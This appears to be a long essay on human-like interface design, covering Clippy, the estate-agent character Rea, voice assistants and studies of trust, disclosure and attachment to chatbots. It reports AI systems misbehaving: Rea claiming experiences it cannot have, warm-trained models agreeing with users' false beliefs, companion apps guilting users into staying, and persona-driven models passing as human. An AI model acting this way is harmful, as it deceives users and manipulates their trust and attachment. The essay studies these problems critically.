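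Tognazzini, who had designed software at Apple and was an amateur magician, thought Laurel and Shneiderman disagreed less than they seemed to. Laurel had argued that the computer should be invisible, so she wasn't defending a computer that posed as a person. Shneiderman had allowed that a cartoon character might appeal to young children. Tognazzini thought stage magicians had solved the ethical problem long ago. A magician is an actor who plays someone with supernatural powers, and this is honest as long as the audience knows it. Making someone pick the seven of diamonds is entertainment in a magic show but cheating in a poker game. The test is whether people have agreed to watch a performance. Someone playing a computer game has agreed, but someone asking a program about a mortgage probably hasn't.

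Laurel and Shneiderman both wanted users to be able to predict what a program would do. A character helps with this only if its visible traits match the program's behaviour, as Crawford's warning implies. A realistic human face leads users to base their predictions on everything they know about people, so many of those predictions will be wrong. A dog or a stick man creates fewer expectations, so the designer has a better chance of meeting them.

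Direct manipulation still has the advantage when a task has objects to display. A user can shrink a picture by dragging its corner without having to understand anyone's personality. Crawford would not have objected to this. He ranked the ways of giving a command by how easily users can reach them, and put clicking or typing directly on the data first and dialog boxes inside other dialog boxes last.

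### An estate agent that makes small talk

Crawford complained that most agents talked at the user and hardly listened. At MIT, Justine Cassell and Timothy Bickmore were already building animated characters that held face-to-face conversations, which they describe in *External Manifestations of Trustworthiness in the Interface* (2000). Their systems took in much more from the user, detecting speech, intonation, gestures and posture, and the characters responded with speech, gaze and gestures of their own.

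One of these characters, Rea, played an estate agent. The program kept a score for its "solidarity" with the user, a rough measure of rapport, and each topic required a minimum score. If the score was too low for a sensitive topic, such as the user's income, the program made small talk to raise it. It also tried to change the subject gradually, for instance from the weather to the weather in Boston, and then to Boston property.

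In a conversation that Cassell and Bickmore published, Rea opens by complaining about the microphone and apologising for its artificial voice. This is close to what Crawford recommended, because users learn immediately that the equipment has limits. But a few lines later, Rea says it almost lost its voice because a recent meeting was so exhausting, which can't have happened to a program.

In preliminary results, users found Rea more competent, reliable and knowledgeable when it made small talk than when it kept to business. Small talk gave the program no more information about apartments, so users' opinion of it improved without a matching improvement in its knowledge. Cassell and Bickmore acknowledged that their subject was how to inspire trust, and wrote that designers would have to rely on their own morals to make technology that deserves it.

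They had also wondered whether they were tricking users, and decided that "nobody was fooled", because nobody left thinking that Rea was alive. But a customer can know that Rea is a program and still overestimate what it knows about apartments, and that mistake could cost money. They added that such a character could trick people out of their credit card numbers no better than a stranger on the street could. This isn't very reassuring, since in the same article they credit eye contact and a winning smile with keeping doors open for travelling salesmen.

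Shneiderman's laboratory had another way to search through many options, which he called dynamic queries. The user adjusts a limit, and a map or diagram immediately shows what still qualifies. Someone looking for an apartment would lower the maximum price and watch the more expensive ones disappear from the map. The user sees every option and doesn't have to trust anyone's recommendation. Cassell and Bickmore could reply that a conversation brings out needs that a customer wouldn't think to enter. In their example, someone who mentions driving a minivan is more likely to have children, and so may need more bedrooms.

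### Crawford's advice after language models

Crawford wrote that designers were "nowhere near smart enough" to create a decent semblance of a person in software, and he expected something like the agent in Apple's film only in the far future. That assumption no longer holds now that language models exist.

Crawford's stick man would now mislead people in the opposite direction, because its squeaky voice and childish English would suggest a stupid program when the program might be able to draft a contract or find an error in someone's code. A model's abilities are also too uneven for a cartoon to convey. It may explain a formula very well without having access to the spreadsheet that contains it. The program can make this clear by saying, "I can see the three columns you pasted, but not the rest of the sheet." Crawford's principle that a program shouldn't appear to offer more than it can deliver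 still holds, but designers now have to apply it to particular things, such as what the model has received and what it will remember, as well as to its general intelligence.

The rule about the first person needs a limit it didn't need in 2002. "I can't find that file" describes something the program tried to do, and hardly anyone would read more into it. A language model can also write "I was worried about you", which implies an experience. By Crawford's reasoning about false expectations, designers should avoid such sentences unless they have good grounds for thinking them true.

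Laurel's comparison with Cinderella has become weaker too, because Cinderella doesn't answer a child's questions or remember what the child told her yesterday. Researchers use "parasocial" for one-sided relationships, such as a viewer's attachment to a television presenter. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that researchers misapply the term to people's relations with conversational agents, taking it to mean "unreal". Because an agent replies, knowing that it is a character may offer the user less protection than it does with Cinderella.

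Bench-Capon and McEnery's argument applied to programs whose messages a programmer had settled in advance, and they accepted that a system with a real model of its user would be different. No programmer wrote a language model's reply, and a hint in one message can affect the answer to the next. The developer still influences what the model writes through training and instructions, and in that way resembles Crawford's dictator. Unlike the dictator, who knows what the law forbids, the developer can't list in advance everything that the model will write.

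Shneiderman's historical evidence is out of date. He cited discontinued products such as Lotus HAL to show that natural-language interfaces were clumsy and slow, but language models can now carry out requests that no menu covers. His criteria are still relevant, because the user of an agent that edits a long document needs to know what it will change and be able to undo it. A designer can combine both approaches by letting people ask for changes in ordinary words, then marking each proposed change in the document for them to accept or reject. The user can then judge the changes directly instead of relying on the agent's description of them.

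Courtesy and normal English are now easy to provide, though *Computers as Bad Social Actors* points out that social cues in the wrong situation can make angry customers angrier. The rule against feigning infallibility is harder to follow. Crawford wanted designers to put an apology wherever programmers had written an assert statement, a line of code that checks whether something is true, as it should be, and raises an alarm if it isn't. Such an apology is meaningful because the program has detected a fault.

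When a language model invents a reference to a book, there may be no warning, and the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. The model may apologise if the user objects, but it may also apologise when the user is wrong. To follow Crawford's rule, developers have to add checks to find such errors, such as running the model's code or looking up the book, and then show users the results.

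## False expectations and misplaced trust

Crawford also proposed a rough measure of how well a program meets its users' expectations. He pictured a program as a branching tree. For a word processor, the top of the tree is a blank page, each keystroke leads down a branch, and the bottom contains every document anyone could type. His measure of "interactive excellence" is the number of states a user can reach (accessible states) divided by the number a user might expect to reach (conceivable states).

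Crawford used made-up figures to illustrate the ratio of what a program lets people do to what they can think of doing. If a writer can conceive of 100 gazillion documents and a word processor can produce 99.9 gazillion of them, the ratio is 0.999. If a player would like to try 100 gazillion things and a game allows 20 gazillion of them, the ratio is 0.20. For the old operating system DOS, the ratio was close to zero, because a user could type almost anything but only a few thousand commands did something useful. Crawford thought programs presented as accepting ordinary English were worse still. Such a program might accept "Pick up the rock" but not "Grab the pebble."

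A designer can raise the ratio by making the program do more or by leading users to expect less. Crawford thought the easiest and most honest way to lower expectations was to tell users what the program can't do. He thought companies seldom did this. He had once searched Apple's website for a page where he could report bugs, and a sentence saying there wasn't one would have saved him the search.

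Human features raise users' expectations of a program without enabling it to do more. For example, an imaginary budgeting program can handle 80 kinds of request, but its menus lead users to expect 100, so the ratio of ability to expectation is 0.80. The company then adds a smiling face that says, "Hi, I'm Penny. Ask me anything about your money." Users now expect the program to handle 400 kinds of request, including questions about whether they can afford a holiday and why they spent so much in March. It can still handle only 80, so the ratio falls to 0.20. To restore the ratio to 0.80 while keeping the face, the programmers would have to add 240 kinds of request.

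The ratio doesn't measure how visible a failure is to the user. DOS showed an error message for an unknown command, so the user was disappointed but knew at once that it hadn't worked. If a program answers every request smoothly, including those it handles badly, the user may never notice a failure and may trust a wrong answer.

### Microsoft's paperclip

Microsoft added the Office Assistant, a cartoon paperclip known as Clippy, to its Office programs in 1997, and it disappointed many people. It came out of a research project whose prototype used far more information about the user than the product did.

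*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how researchers first tested whether anyone could tell what a spreadsheet user needed just by watching the screen. Excel experts in a separate room watched the user's screen and typed advice, which users thought came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what users were trying to do, but they found it difficult and were often unsure. When they guessed wrong, users still read the advice carefully and often tried the features it mentioned. The experts took this as confirmation and gave more advice of the same kind, which drew the user further from the task. Many users took the system seriously even though they knew it was experimental.

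The researchers then built a prototype that used signs such as searching through several menus, pausing after a burst of activity, or undoing a command to calculate the probability that the user wanted help. Suppose, for illustration, that users want help 10% of the time. They pause in 60% of the moments when they want help and in 20% of the others, perhaps because the telephone has rung. A pause then raises the probability that the user wants help from 10% to 25%. Suppose also that users search through menus in 50% of the moments when they want help and in 10% of the others. If the two signs are otherwise independent, a pause together with a menu search raises the probability to about 63%.

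The prototype covered about 40 kinds of problem in Excel. It gave less weight to older actions, combined the user's actions with any question the user typed, and kept a record of tasks the user had already mastered. It offered unrequested help only when the probability passed a threshold the user could change with a slider. If the user ignored the small window, it disappeared with a brief apology.

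Most of this was missing from Office 97. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the released version covered thousands of goals but kept no lasting record of the user and did not estimate the user's skill. It considered only the most recent actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. The probability calculation was available only to users who asked for help. Horvitz adds in *Lumiere Project* that the Office team used fairly simple rules to bring the character forward with tips, and that the researchers had worried this would distract people. The paperclip therefore interrupted users without the calculation meant to predict when an interruption would be welcome.

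Experienced users found Clippy, Microsoft's Office assistant, condescending, according to SIGCIS's *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, and new users grew tired of seeing the same suggestion repeatedly. Chris Pratley, a Microsoft engineer, said that the team had optimised it for first-time use. Clifford Nass and Reeves had consulted on Microsoft's Office work, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky recalls in his memoir *Hardcore Software*. Nass said that, judged as a person, the paperclip was "utterly clueless and oblivious to the appropriate ways to treat people". BBC Science Focus' *We all hated Clippy the Microsoft Office assistant* uses his remark to argue that lifelike features can backfire.

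Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, investigated whether the idea of Word's paperclip assistant or its execution was at fault. The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* reports that he interviewed Word users and ran an experiment with different characters. The Ladders quotes his conclusion that if a program acts like a person, "users will expect more from the interface than it is capable of". But in Swartz's *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, the effect of a character's appearance depended on what the program called it, and the character's manners also mattered.

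We can't tell from the paperclip's history how much of the dislike was due to its face. Microsoft added a character and removed most of the prototype's restraint in offering help in the same product, and unwanted tips from a plain grey box would have annoyed people too. The face probably led people to call the paperclip rude when they would have called a box badly designed.

### Voice assistants

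The voices of Siri, Alexa and similar assistants raised users' expectations. In *Like Having a Really bad PA* (personal assistant), Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people who used these systems and found that their expectations were far from what the systems could do. Most kept to simple tasks such as checking the weather or setting a reminder, and they were reluctant to trust the assistant with anything complicated. The companies had also written witty replies to playful questions, which encouraged people to expect more intelligence than they found when they asked for something useful.

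Crawford's criticism of programs that claimed to accept English also applies to these voice assistants. A microphone gives users the impression that any sentence will work. Direct manipulation shows the available objects on the screen, but these assistants gave users nothing to look at, so they had to learn the limits through failed requests.

Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common this was. In one survey from the period, 98% of iPhone users had tried Siri but only 30% used it regularly. Disappointment could explain the difference, but so could embarrassment about talking to a phone in public.

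People become more cautious after failures of this kind, sometimes too cautious. Someone who has decided that an assistant can only set timers has no reason to check whether it has improved.

### Changing only the wording or the face

To isolate the effect of human features, researchers have to change them without changing the program's abilities. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) came close to testing Crawford's ratio in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. Each of the 260 participants talked to a chatbot that was secretly played by a person. The researchers varied only the comparison used to introduce it, so some participants expected a highly competent partner and others expected a much less competent one, like a toddler. The people playing the chatbot didn't know which introduction each participant had read.

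Participants who expected less competence rated the chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again. This supports pseudo-anthropomorphization, Crawford's advice to give a limited program an openly limited character. However, in another of the experiments, descriptions that promised more competence made people more eager to try a system. A company that wants new customers therefore has a reason to promise too much, even if many of those customers later leave.

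In 1982, Quintanar and colleagues gave students a quiz program with either human-like or machine-like messages. Students with the human-like version scored better but thought the computer was less honest. They also spent longer on the quiz, which may explain the better scores.

Brennan and Ohaeri found in 1994 that people wrote more to a program when its messages sounded human. The extra words can help if the program uses them. But if it only picks out a date and a destination, human-sounding messages encourage people to explain things that it will ignore.

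In the same year, Walker, Sproull and Subramani published *Using a Human Face in an Interface*. Some participants read a questionnaire on a screen, while others heard the same questions from a synthetic talking face. Those with the face spent more time on their answers, made fewer mistakes and wrote more comments, though the voice may have contributed. Compared with a neutral face, a stern one led participants to take more time, make fewer mistakes and comment more, but they liked the face and the experience less. A designer who wants careful survey answers might accept that, but it would be a bad choice for a program that people use every day.

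Human features can also make people trust a machine more without giving them a good reason to. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) cites experiments in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which revealed anything about how well it drove. In another experiment it cites, people were slower to lose trust in an agent that made mistakes when the agent was human-like.

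### When conversation no longer reveals the limits

A few unusual sentences were enough to expose ELIZA or an early voice assistant. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) show how much harder this has become. They had 126 students and 158 people recruited online play Turing's imitation game, in which each judge had up to five minutes to question a person and a program at the same time.

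The researchers told some of the models only to convince the judge that they were human, and gave them some background information. They also gave others a persona, that of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. In a later test with new participants, every conversation lasted 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. The table shows how often judges took the program for the human.

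| Program | Up to 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMA 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

A judge guessing at random would pick the program as the human half the time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than that, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed with. Judges who knew a lot about language models or often used chatbots were not consistently better at spotting them.

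Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Questions about human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models learn from so much writing about them. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the program's instructions, but few did.

The persona made a large difference, and companies don't usually tell their chatbots to pose as introverted teenagers. The test also measures how well a program fits people's idea of a human, rather than how much it can do. Some judges judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude and they expected an AI to be more polite. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so judges could recognize a model as a machine because it answered every question correctly.

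The result still matters to people who know they are using a chatbot. If 15 minutes of conversation can't reveal whether a person is on the other end, ordinary chat is unlikely to reveal which questions the program will get wrong.

### Trust in wrong answers

People tend to overestimate how often language models are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed participants models' answers to questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants were too confident in the answers, though they saw only text, without a face or voice. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

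A voice can increase people's trust in a program, according to the 2024 study *Believing Anthropomorphism* by Cohn and colleagues. They had 2,165 Americans use a simulated language model that displayed text, with or without speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Participants rated the information as more accurate when the program spoke. The word "I" also raised the accuracy ratings, but only for one of the topics. These ratings were opinions, so they don't show how often people would have acted on a mistake.

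Colombatto and colleagues compared how people used advice with the kinds of mind they attributed to ChatGPT. They asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, showed them an answer presented as ChatGPT's, and let them change their own answers. The advice actually came from earlier human participants, which let the researchers control its quality. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

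Each question had only two possible answers, so when the participant and the advice disagreed, one of them had to be right. Both were right about equally often overall, so following the advice was no better than ignoring it. Participants followed it in 58% of disagreements, and their final answers were hardly more accurate than their first ones. They became no more cautious in the second half of the task. But the task was short and the advice usually agreed with them, so they had little chance to notice its errors.

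Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Those who credited it with more intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, followed its advice considerably more often. Those who credited it with more experience, such as happiness or fear, followed it slightly less. The researchers found strong evidence that people who think ChatGPT is conscious do not follow its advice more. These people did report trusting it more in general, so asking participants only about their trust would have been misleading about how they acted.

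This suggests that, for factual questions, the main worry is people's belief that the program knows the answer. A notice saying that a chatbot has no feelings might do little to stop people from believing its mistakes. However, the researchers measured beliefs and did not change them, so the belief in intelligence may not be what made people follow the advice. For example, being unsure of their geography might lead people both to think ChatGPT is clever and to welcome its help. Beliefs about emotion may also matter more for advice about a marriage than for a question about Colombia's population.

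*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which people were randomly assigned to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models. A follow-up study repeated this result but found a more complicated pattern in how much people relied on the models' factual answers, so changing what people believe about a model doesn't automatically change how they use it.

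Trust also grows with use. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants adjusted a chatbot's personality and reported more trust in automation after talking to it than before. The researchers think both the chatbot's manner and how well it worked contributed. They compared participants' ratings only with their own earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how much a plainer chatbot would have raised trust.

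Training a model to sound friendly can make its answers worse. In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to reply more warmly. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks such as answering medical questions. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. In Crawford's terms, this kind of training can raise what people expect from a program while reducing what it can do. Other ways of making a model friendly may not have this effect, but a developer would have to test for it.

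### Remedies in the interface

One remedy is for the program to express doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right. The improvement seemed to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

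A designer who removed every "I" to make a program seem less human might therefore weaken a useful warning. Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues (2024) point out in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* that expressions of uncertainty remind some people of human hesitation but strike others as objective and machine-like. A designer sometimes has to choose between making a program seem less human and making people less likely to believe its mistakes.

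Expressed doubt is useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. If a model hedges everything, users will either ignore the warnings or reject good answers along with bad ones. Steyvers and colleagues rewrote explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities. Participants were then better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

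Evidence that users can check also helps. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested 308 people and found that adding an explanation made them rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the program also gave sources or when the explanation contained contradictions. Developers can provide sources, and they could train a program to point out contradictions in its explanations.

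The evidence for removing human-like wording is weaker. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) collects ways of rewriting a model's output to make it seem less human, such as cutting claims to have feelings. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie, Druga and colleagues tested this kind of change by showing 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products in either human-like or plainer language. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products with human-like descriptions, and the kind of product mattered more than the wording. This doesn't show that the wording of a chatbot's replies is harmless, because reading a product description is very different from using a chatbot for a month.

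A badly written disclaimer may backfire. Cheng and colleagues cite a chatbot that wrote that happiness was different "for an AI like me". The sentence discloses that the user is talking to a machine, but it also suggests that the machine has its own kind of happiness. They argue that developers need to test such remedies because some can increase anthropomorphism. There is good reason to remove claims like this one even if they have no effect on factual errors, because emotional reliance has its own risks.

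Designers can also stop imitating conversation altogether. Cheng and Murthy (2026) argue in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that the layout of a chat window encourages people to see a person behind it, regardless of the wording. The window looks like a messaging app, the two sides take turns, and blinking dots make computation look like thought. In January 2026, Claude's opening screen carried a notice that Claude was an AI and could make mistakes, but it was in the smallest type on the page.

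So and colleagues suggest using the wait for a reply to show how the system works, with animations about the data, labour and energy behind it. They also describe an existing music system that puts a language model inside a boombox and creates music to suit a user's dancing. People are unlikely to mistake a boombox for a friend, but it has one obvious use, while a general chatbot has thousands. The researchers offer their designs as a provocation and did not measure whether the designs make people more careful. They accept that their approach would make programs less convenient. An animation about energy use also wouldn't tell a user whether the answer that follows is correct.

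Lee and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one or more passages that a language model had written in response to the same question. When the passages disagreed, participants thought less of the model's abilities but understood the information better, and the benefit was greatest with two passages. Even a reader who knows nothing about the subject can see that at least one of two conflicting answers is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because the model may have made the same mistake twice.

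## Private disclosure, attachment and harm

Someone who trusts a chatbot too much may act on a wrong answer, but confiding in one carries other risks, even if every answer is sensible. The person's secrets end up on a company's computers, and the habit of confiding can become a need.

The usual explanation is that attachment develops in steps. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has quarrelled with his sister, and it replies, "That sounds exhausting. Has it been like this for long?" The sympathetic wording makes him feel heard, so he tells it more, including things he hasn't told his friends. He comes back the next evening, and after a few weeks he takes every quarrel to the chatbot first and feels uneasy when he can't reach it.

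Researchers can randomly assign people to a warmer or colder chatbot, and to personal or impersonal topics. These experiments show that warmer chatbots make people feel more understood, slightly more comfortable disclosing things and slightly more reliant. Researchers would find it much harder to assign someone a feeling of being heard, and the main trials didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the claim that each step causes the next is mostly an inference.

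Human-like cues also tend to have modest effects. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of text chatbots in which such cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses. The effect varied with the kind of cue and the task.

### What people tell a computer

Long before chatbots could hold a conversation, people revealed more on a computer form than in a face-to-face interview, especially about sensitive matters. Weisband and Kiesler found this by combining the results of earlier studies in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (1996). They also found that the difference had shrunk over the years.

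A form has no face, so people's candour on one may not carry over to a human-like program. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) tested this in *It's Only a Computer* with an animated interviewer that asked people about their health and feelings. They told some participants that the interviewer was automatic and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

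People can also give fuller answers in conversation than on a form. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Ziang Xiao and colleagues (2020) gave about 600 people open-ended survey questions, half through a web form and half through a chatbot. The people who used the chatbot gave more informative and more relevant answers. But the researchers were measuring the quality of survey answers, and a fuller answer about a film doesn't show that someone would tell a chatbot more about their private life.

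In the study Dolan described, people told a chatbot more when they believed it was human, the opposite of the result with the animated interviewer. The results may differ because people wanted different things from the conversations. Someone answering questions about their drinking has reason to fear judgement and will prefer that nobody is there, while someone looking for sympathy may find it easier to open up to a person who can give it.

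In *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026), students described ChatGPT as a low-risk place to disclose things without being judged. A good deal of disclosure therefore doesn't require anthropomorphism.

A user who confides in a chatbot because they think nobody is there is also mistaken, since the company that runs it receives every word. In Suchman's study of copier users, the machine received much less than the users expressed. With a chatbot, that discrepancy is partly reversed, because the company receives more than the user realizes.

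King and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six large American developers. All six appeared to train their models on people's chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely. Even deleted conversations may be kept. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, though the obligation ended that autumn. Therapists have a professional duty of confidentiality, and courts usually can't make them reveal what a patient said, but conversations with a general chatbot have no equivalent protection.

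### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

The best-known trial of attachment came from MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They divided participants into nine groups by how they talked to it and what they talked about. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Their conversations were personal ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life"), impersonal (such as how historical events shaped technology), or about anything they liked.

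The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, which includes distress at being separated from it, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use. The main results come from comparisons of very different strength:

| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in which group? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Either voice against text, at equal daily use | Yes | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice |
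| Personal against open-ended topics, at equal daily use | Yes | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use |
| Heavier against lighter daily use | No | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with people |
| End of the study against the beginning | No | Slightly less loneliness, and less time with people |

In the first row, people who typed disclosed more and became more dependent than people who spoke, even though speech is a stronger human cue than text. This is hard to reconcile with the view that human features are what make people attached. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, since nobody in the room can overhear it, and that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them. Among heavier users, the advantage of voice disappeared, and those with the neutral voice showed more problematic use and spent less time with people than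 those who used text.

Participants spent about 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice led people to talk longer. Comparing the groups "at equal daily use" therefore leaves out any harm the voice does by taking up more of the day. The differences between the assigned groups were small in any case.

The third row doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonely, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Someone whose month is going badly may both feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial also ended it more dependent, which suggests that some of the difference comes from who is drawn to such programs.

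The last row can't show that ChatGPT relieved loneliness, because the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could have caused the change. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so we can learn little from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also examined ordinary use of ChatGPT and found that a small number of people had a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

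### The same model, warmer and colder

A larger British experiment changed the chatbot's manner more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a pattern of internal activity in the language model Llama 3.1 that went with relationship-seeking behaviour: joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing personal interest in the user. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold and formal to extremely friendly. Users couldn't switch versions by asking for a different tone.

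In one study, 2,028 British adults talked to a model on weekdays for four weeks. Random assignment determined which version of the model they used, whether they discussed personal matters or political questions, and whether the model could remember earlier chats. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Averaged over the month, the friendly versions differed from the cold ones as follows, on scales from 0 to 100:

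| Measure | Friendly versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Reliance, such as acting on the model's advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | 2.5 points higher |
| Helpfulness | No clear difference |

Comfort in sharing averaged 68 and was high for every version, even the cold ones. Friendliness increased it only a little. Because the table compares friendly models with ones made deliberately colder than usual, it overstates the effect of making an ordinary chatbot somewhat warmer.

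Over the month, people's attachment grew while their enjoyment fell. The friendly versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. The researchers describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, which is also how psychologists describe some addictions.

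The feeling of being understood declined over the same weeks. This counts against the simple story about the man and his sister, because if feeling heard kept people attached, the feeling and the attachment should have risen together. Habit might explain the difference, or people may be sad to lose a routine they no longer find very rewarding.

At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Crawford's wife was answering a farewell that AOL had put on her screen, but these participants started the goodbye themselves. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in another study who had had a single conversation, although participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. If politeness were the only reason, the rates would probably have been similar.

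Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. There was roughly one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a friendly version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the friendly version was combined with personal topics. These are early signs of dependence, measured by questionnaire, and most of the people who showed them were probably far from having a clinical problem.

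In the British study, talking about personal matters increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with talking about politics. This supports the idea that disclosure leads to reliance, but Fang and colleagues made a different comparison and found less dependence after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. Part of the British result may come from the topic rather than from disclosure, because a person who discusses a quarrel gets advice they can act on, while a person who debates tax policy gets much less to rely on.

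Using a friendly version of the model for four weeks had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People felt slightly better straight after talking to it, but this effect shrank over time. The friendly versions also made participants more likely to see the model as a friend and raised their belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.9 points, though most still didn't believe it. A single conversation had no such effect.

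People became most attached to a moderately friendly version of the model, and less attached to the most effusive one. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level of friendliness. Developers often train models on people's ratings of single replies, which measure the early appeal but not its later decline.

### People who choose a companion

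Most participants in these trials were not looking for an artificial friend. People who are may differ from the participants in loneliness, temperament or circumstances. Researchers also can't randomly assign people to fall in love with one.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Using it for companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later, partly through less contact with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can recover the missing answers. People may also turn to a companion because their friendships are already fading, in which case companion use would be a result of reduced contact rather than its cause.

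Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 young adults with AI partners through diaries and interviews. Participants reported better well-being, new social skills and higher standards for how a future partner should treat them. They also said the relationship was like a drug they couldn't quit, and that it left them less interested in romance with people. Four made remarks suggesting that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. The study shows that benefit and dependence can occur in the same person, but its sample is too small and self-selected to show how often either occurs.

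Some companies add pressure to keep talking that has little to do with a chatbot's human-like manner. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how popular companion apps replied when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies pressured the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies kept people talking longer, often out of curiosity or anger. A designer could remove these replies without otherwise changing the character.

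### Benefits

The evidence for benefits has similar weaknesses. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Participants had expected a smaller effect. The control group makes this stronger evidence than the before-and-after change in the MIT trial. But the study measured relief minutes after a conversation, and that kind of effect faded in the British experiment. A week is also too short to show whether people end up seeing less of their friends.

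Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they have the same limitations as accounts of harm. A survey can't show what those students would have done without Replika, and people it had failed were less likely to still be using it.

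The best evidence that a chatbot can help people comes from Therabot, a program built for treatment. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it in a trial of 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Over four weeks, symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among users with depression, considerably more than in a group on a waiting list. That could be a large benefit for someone who would otherwise wait months for a therapist, as many of Colby's patients in effect did. However, a waiting list doesn't control for the effects of receiving attention and expecting to improve. Clinical staff also supervised the conversations, so we can't assume the result holds for general chatbots that people use without supervision.

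### Delusion and self-harm

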